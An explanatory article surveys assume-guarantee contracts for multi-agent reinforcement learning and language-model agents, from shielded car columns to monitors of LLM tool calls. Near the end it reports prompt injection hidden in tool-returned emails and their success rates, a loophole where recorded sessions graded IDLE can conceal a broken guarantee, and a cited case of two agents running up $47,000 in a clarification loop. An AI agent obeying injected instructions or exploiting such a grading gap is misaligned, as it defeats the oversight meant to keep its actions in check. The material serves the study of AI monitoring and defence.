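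An automaton describes the team's task. Its transitions are events such as "a piece presses the yellow plate", and two routes lead to its final state. On one route, the team has to press the yellow plate twice. Only the knight can get there the first time, by jumping over walls. The second time, the rook has to press it while the knight holds the blue plate. Earlier methods treated both presses as the same event, so an agent whose task included one press had to keep track of the other. Klukas and Neary index each press separately, so they can assign the two presses to different pieces.

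For every indexed event, Klukas and Neary build an automaton whose state is *armed* (the team may still need the event), *active* (the team can perform it now) or *resolved* (the team will never need it again). An agent only has to hear about events that change this status. They prove that these automata, running together, reproduce the team's automaton exactly, provided the team's automaton is deterministic and has a single final state that can be reached from every state. Dividing the goal, which was the hard part for the two trains in the tunnel, is automatic here because the team performs one event at a time and someone else has already written the task as a list of events.

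A contract has five parts:

- the *subtask*, which is a set of indexed events;
- the *automaton* that tracks these events;
- a *timeout* for each event;
- the *success probability* with which an agent must perform each event before its timeout;
- the *dispatch* rule, which picks the event to attempt next.

The contract doesn't specify an agent, so any piece that meets the requirements can take it on. It also has no separate clause for the assumption, which is part of the definition of success. An event's success probability is the lowest over all the states the maze may be in when the event's turn comes. The knight therefore relies on its predecessors to have finished, but not on the exact state in which they left the maze.

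This definition also explains how local rates combine. If the team follows one route with k events, it succeeds with probability at least

p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ.

The events need not be independent, since each pᵢ already holds from the worst state that the earlier events can leave behind.

### Assign, train, reassess

At the start, nobody knows which piece is good at what. The training algorithm finds out by repeating three steps.

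1. An optimiser chooses a route, an agent for each event and a target rate for each event. The targets must add up to the success required of the team, and exceed the agents' present rates by as little as possible in total.
2. The agents that fall short of their targets train on those events.
3. The algorithm measures each policy again in 128 test episodes.

Once an agent has used up its training allowance for an event, the optimiser treats the agent's rate for that event as fixed. The loop ends when no agent falls short, when no plan can reach the team's target, or when the training budget runs out.

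In the maze, the optimiser first assigned the yellow plate to the king. After about 0.94 million nominal training steps, the king succeeded at that plate 1 per cent of the time and on the final stretch to the throne 55 per cent of the time. The optimiser then switched to the other route, assigned two of that route's plates to the knight, and briefly tried a different order for the two simultaneous presses. By 2.75 million steps, the six events listed for the chosen route had estimated rates of at least 0.98, and the product of those rates was about 0.96. The team then got the king to the throne in the one run that Klukas and Neary recorded, which shows that the loop can work but not how reliably.

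For that they used three other benchmarks, with five random seeds each and 50 final tests per seed. In two of them, agents on a grid press buttons for one another; in the third, two cooks share a pot. The trained teams succeeded in every final test on all three, while the reliability of three baseline methods varied by benchmark. With no failures in 250 tests per benchmark, the true failure rate could still be about 1 per cent.

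The baselines also took 7 to 11 times as long to train, for example 1,400 seconds against 132 for the cooks. These times come from separate pilots with three seeds, a cap of 100,000 steps and a single processor thread. They measure how long a given amount of training takes, not how long it takes to reach a given success rate. The baselines trained neural networks, whereas Klukas and Neary's agents filled in tables, so the pilots don't show how much of the gap is due to the contracts.

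The probabilities in the contracts are also estimates. At 95 per cent confidence, 128 successes in 128 tests show only that the true rate is at least about 97.7 per cent, and six events at that rate would give the team an 87 per cent chance of success. The definition requires the worst starting state, but the tests sample starting states instead of searching for it. Klukas and Neary say that their estimates are not certified bounds.

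More importantly, the method assumes that while one piece acts, the others idle, and that an idle agent neither changes the environment nor gets in another agent's way. In the maze this is true by construction, because pieces can share a cell and an idle piece keeps its plate pressed. It would be false for the train that parks in the tunnel, and an aircraft in flight cannot idle at all. The model also has no adversary, so moves go astray at random rather than when they would do the most harm, and no partner ever leaves its plate. Klukas and Neary name the idle assumption as one to relax in future work.

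### Neighbours that do their worst within their contract

*Assume-Guarantee Reinforcement Learning* (Kazemi, Perez and colleagues, 2023) keeps an adversary during training. One of its examples is a network of nine road junctions, each with a learning traffic light that must keep every queue to at most 20 cars for 100 steps. Each light trains on the assumption that its neighbours keep their queues within the same limit. This reasoning is circular, as it was for the two copying processes, and the same induction resolves it, provided all queues start short.

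To go beyond safety, Kazemi and colleagues let each component observe its neighbours' progress towards their goals, though not their full state. A traffic light sees only whether a neighbouring queue has fewer than 10 cars, 10 to 20, or more. Each component then learns by playing a game:

1. An opponent picks what the component will observe next, from the observations that are possible at the neighbour's present stage.
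2. The component chooses its action.
3. The opponent fills in the neighbour's exact state, in the way that hurts most.

Let v₁ and v₂ be the success probabilities that two components can secure in their games. Kazemi and colleagues prove that together

P(φ₁ ∧ φ₂) ≥ v₁ × v₂.

The multiplication relies on the model's assumption that, given the current states and actions, chance acts on each component independently. A rainstorm that slows all nine junctions at once would violate this assumption unless the state recorded the weather. The bound also falls quickly as the network grows. If each of the nine junctions guaranteed a probability of 0.95, the guarantee for the whole network would be only 0.63.

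Training takes little computation when the components are alike. Kazemi and colleagues trained one policy using a room and its two neighbours, in ten minutes on a laptop, and used it in every room of a ring of sixteen heated rooms. Training for the traffic lights took 100 minutes.

### Shields that rely on other shields

A low probability of failure may not be enough for a car. A *shield* gives a firm guarantee by allowing, in each state, only the actions that keep the system in its winning region, which one can compute backwards as for the two aircraft. The policy chooses freely among these actions, so the proof covers every shielded policy, including a half-trained one, and nobody has to inspect the network. But the engineer needs a model of the system, and the computation grows exponentially with the number of variables.

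In *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems*, Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling (2024) compute a separate small shield for each agent. Their main example is a column of cars. Every car except the front one is an agent that chooses once a second whether to accelerate, brake or hold its speed, and it must keep the gap to the car ahead between 0 and 200 metres.

Only the last car in the column can be shielded on its own. If car 1 hits car 2 from behind, both stop, and car 2 can no longer control its distance from car 3. Car 2 cannot prevent this because it has no influence over car 1. Its shield therefore has to assume that car 1 will not hit it, which car 1's shield can guarantee.

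The general rule puts the agents in an order, with safety goals φ₁ to φₙ that together imply the goal of the team. For each agent i, one computes a shield that uses only what agent i observes and passes this check:

if all actions already respect φ₁, …, φᵢ₋₁, then agent i's shield ensures φᵢ.

If every agent has such a shield, and the shields together always allow at least one joint action, the team satisfies all the goals. Each agent relies only on agents earlier in the order, so the argument is not circular. The agents don't need to communicate on the road, because the shields already encode how responsibility is divided.

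Brorholt and colleagues tried to compute a single shield for a whole column of three cars, but stopped after 12 hours, when the computation was less than 3 per cent complete. When they cut the maximum gap from 200 metres to 50, the single shield took 78 minutes to compute, compared with 3 seconds for the separate shields. At the full 200 metres, one car's shield took 6.5 seconds, and because the cars are alike, the same shield served all nine agents in a column of ten.

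The agents then learned to follow closely by minimizing the sum of the gaps over 100 seconds. Training them one after another reduced this sum to 26,435 on average, from 71,871 for random driving behind the shields. One policy that controlled all nine cars hardly improved on random driving, although in theory it could have done better. Brorholt and colleagues observed no safety violations. They supplied the goals φᵢ by hand and describe finding them as an art.

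### Shields without an order

Some teams have no suitable order. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) gives the smallest example. Two agents each choose 0 or 1, and the outcome is unsafe only if both choose 1. If each agent's shield must ensure safety whatever the partner does, it forbids that agent from choosing 1. These shields rule out the best safe behaviour if the team gets the most reward when agent 1 chooses 1 and agent 2 chooses 0. If agent 2 promises always to choose 0, agent 1's shield can allow 1, and the best safe behaviour is available again.

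Adalat and colleagues certify all the promises together, using the backward calculation from the aircraft case. Here a state survives only if no promise is broken there and each agent can be given a non-empty set of allowed actions such that *every* combination of one allowed action per agent leads to another surviving state. If the initial state survives, each agent can choose any action from its own set without knowing what the others choose. The promises may depend on one another, since all of them are safety properties and the proof again goes step by step.

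They too have a pressure-plate task, in which two holders open doors for a runner. The holders promise not to leave their plates before the runner reaches its goal, and the runner's shield relies on this promise when it lets the runner through the doors. Each holder's shield enforces the promise by removing the option of leaving, whereas the knight in Klukas and Neary's maze stays on its plate because idle agents stay in place in the model.

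A learning algorithm then chooses among the certified sets of promises according to the reward the team earns under each, and switches only between episodes. Adalat and colleagues tried this in six environments, in three of which no ordinary separate shield could enforce the safety goal. Where such shields existed, the promises improved on them, and rewards approached those of a centrally controlled team.

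### Checking what a language model does with its tools

The shields above require a model of how every action changes the world. No such model exists for a *language-model agent*, in which a language model decides which external programs, or *tools*, to call, for instance to send an email or refund a customer. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) therefore monitors the agent's tool calls without changing the language model.

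Their contracts have an assumption about what the environment supplies, such as permissions and tool results, and a guarantee about what the agent does. Both are temporal formulas over a finite session. The basic propositions are tests an ordinary program can run, such as whether the agent calls a certain tool, how often it has done so, or whether an amount is below a limit.

In the running example, the guarantee requires an approval, forbids refunds before it, and caps a refund at $42. After the approval arrives, the agent proposes to refund $50. The monitor evaluates the call before the tool runs, finds that it would permanently violate the guarantee, and blocks it. The agent receives the reason and can try again.

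At every point a contract has one of three verdicts:

- *IDLE*: the assumption has failed for good, so the contract asks nothing more of the agent.
- *FAIL*: the guarantee has failed for good, and the assumption has not.
- *ACTIVE*: neither has happened. The agent may still owe something, such as a confirmation after a refund.

If the session ends with a confirmation outstanding, ACTIVE turns into FAIL. If the session violated the assumption at any point, the final verdict is IDLE, even if the agent broke its guarantee first. This second rule reopens the loophole in E ⇒ M that the copying processes exposed. A live monitor would already have blocked the call that broke the guarantee, but anyone grading recorded sessions has to check the intermediate verdicts as well.

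Xiao and colleagues tested live monitoring on customer-service tasks from seven domains. The written rules permit some of these tasks and forbid others. The agent used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model from 2025.

| Supervision | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked | Extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 32% | – |
| Rules in the agent's instructions | 64% | 94% | 0.9 s |
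| A second language model judges each call | 24% | 98% | 1.3 s |
| Contracts | 90% | 98% | 0.1 s |

With a weaker model, written instructions blocked only 45 per cent of the forbidden tasks, while the contracts still blocked 98 per cent. The agent also completed fewer of the permitted tasks, 68 per cent instead of 90.

These contracts came from the same published rules that the benchmark uses for scoring. When Xiao and colleagues replayed 5,435 recorded sessions that contained rule violations, the contracts caught about 75 per cent of them. They attribute the rest to requirements that no contract covered, so the monitor is reliable for the contracts it has.

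Attackers can also hide instructions in text that a tool returns, such as an email. On recorded runs of GPT-4o, contracts written without knowledge of the attacks cut the attackers' success rate from 47.7 to 11.1 per cent. Contracts derived from the attacks cut it to 0.79 per cent, but they were tested on those same attacks, so this is weak evidence of how well they would stop new ones. Most of the attacks that got through involved no harmful tool call. Some distracted the agent or made it write something false in its reply.

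### Three layers and their arithmetic

Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, argue that no single check of this sort can make an agent safe. Their example is a robot in a care home that has to visit three rooms and bring water where needed. One can check before the robot moves whether its plan matches the caregiver's wishes and the home's rules. Checking whether the rooms are accessible that day requires sensor data, and whether the arm presses too hard only becomes clear during the handover. They assign these questions to a *user*, an *operational* and a *functional* layer, respectively. Each layer has a contract that holds with some probability, and its guarantee is the next layer's assumption.

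One could object that a single monitor running from start to finish would get all this information in time. The paper's answer is that such a monitor would contain the three stages. That is fair, but it makes the claim mostly about when to check, rather than how many layers to build. The functional layer has little to do for a refund agent, which has no body.

The robot is safe if all three guarantees hold. With probabilities p_U, p_O and p_F for the layers,

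P(safe) ≥ p_U + p_O + p_F − 2.

Three layers that each hold with probability 0.99 therefore hold together with probability at least 0.97. Bensalem and colleagues also give the exact probability, which is p_U times the probability of the operational guarantee given the user guarantee, times the probability of the functional guarantee given both.

Neither formula assumes that failures are independent, which matters because the layers may share one language model and its mistakes. Suppose each of the three layers holds with probability 0.9. The robot is safe with probability 0.73 if the failures are independent, 0.9 if the layers always fail together, and 0.7 if no two ever fail together. Shared mistakes make the simple bound too pessimistic, as Bensalem and colleagues say, but the bound still holds. Shared mistakes are dangerous where one layer is supposed to catch what another missed. Two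 checks that each miss a tenth of the errors together miss a hundredth if they are independent, but a tenth if they miss the same errors.

One of the paper's bounds fails when layers make the same mistakes. It adds the probability of each pair of layers failing together to the simple bound. If all three layers fail together a tenth of the time and never otherwise, this gives 0.7 + 0.3 = 1, even though the robot is unsafe a tenth of the time. Adding only two thirds of the summed pair probabilities is always valid, and in this case gives the correct 0.9.

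Obtaining the probabilities is harder. Every step of an agent's session depends on the steps before it, so the usual confidence formulas for independent samples don't apply, and each new version of the language model makes the old estimates obsolete. The chain of contracts also rests on assumptions that it doesn't verify. The operational layer assumes that the user layer interpreted the caregiver correctly, and the functional layer relies on a picture of the world that comes from sensors. Xiao and colleagues' monitor likewise depends on the surrounding software to report every call faithfully.

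### When one agent departs from its contract

Most of these guarantees no longer hold once a partner breaks its promise. If car 1 loses its shield, the proof for car 2 no longer applies, though car 2's shield still allows the same actions. Xiao and colleagues' scheme treats other agents as part of the environment, so a partner's failure can turn a contract IDLE just when the remaining agent's good behaviour matters most. The flight controller that could stop serving planes after the hundredth had the same defect.

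Bensalem and colleagues want guarantees to weaken in proportion to the breach, which requires measuring how far a behaviour is from the promised one. Such measures exist for speeds and delays, but not yet for the meaning of a plan. Their architecture also covers only a single agent. When there are several, agents treat one another's messages as evidence, so a misled agent can mislead the next even if no message is malicious. Bensalem and colleagues propose a further layer that traces each instruction back to a human who had the authority to give it, but leave this as an open problem.

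*Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) takes a cruder approach, which is to stop the agent. Its contracts are budgets of computation, tool calls and time. An agent that exceeds a budget enters the state VIOLATED, and the system terminates it. Ye and Tan cite a team of four agents in 2025, two of which kept asking each other for clarification for eleven days and ran up a bill of $47,000. They see no use for penalties, because such an agent exists for only one task. Retaliation, which held the scheduler and the driver to their script, works only when the partner still has something to lose.

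Termination limits an agent's resource use but does not guarantee the behavior other agents rely on. If the system stops a plate holder for exceeding its budget, the runner's safety depends on whether the stopped holder stays on its plate, which a budget contract doesn't cover.
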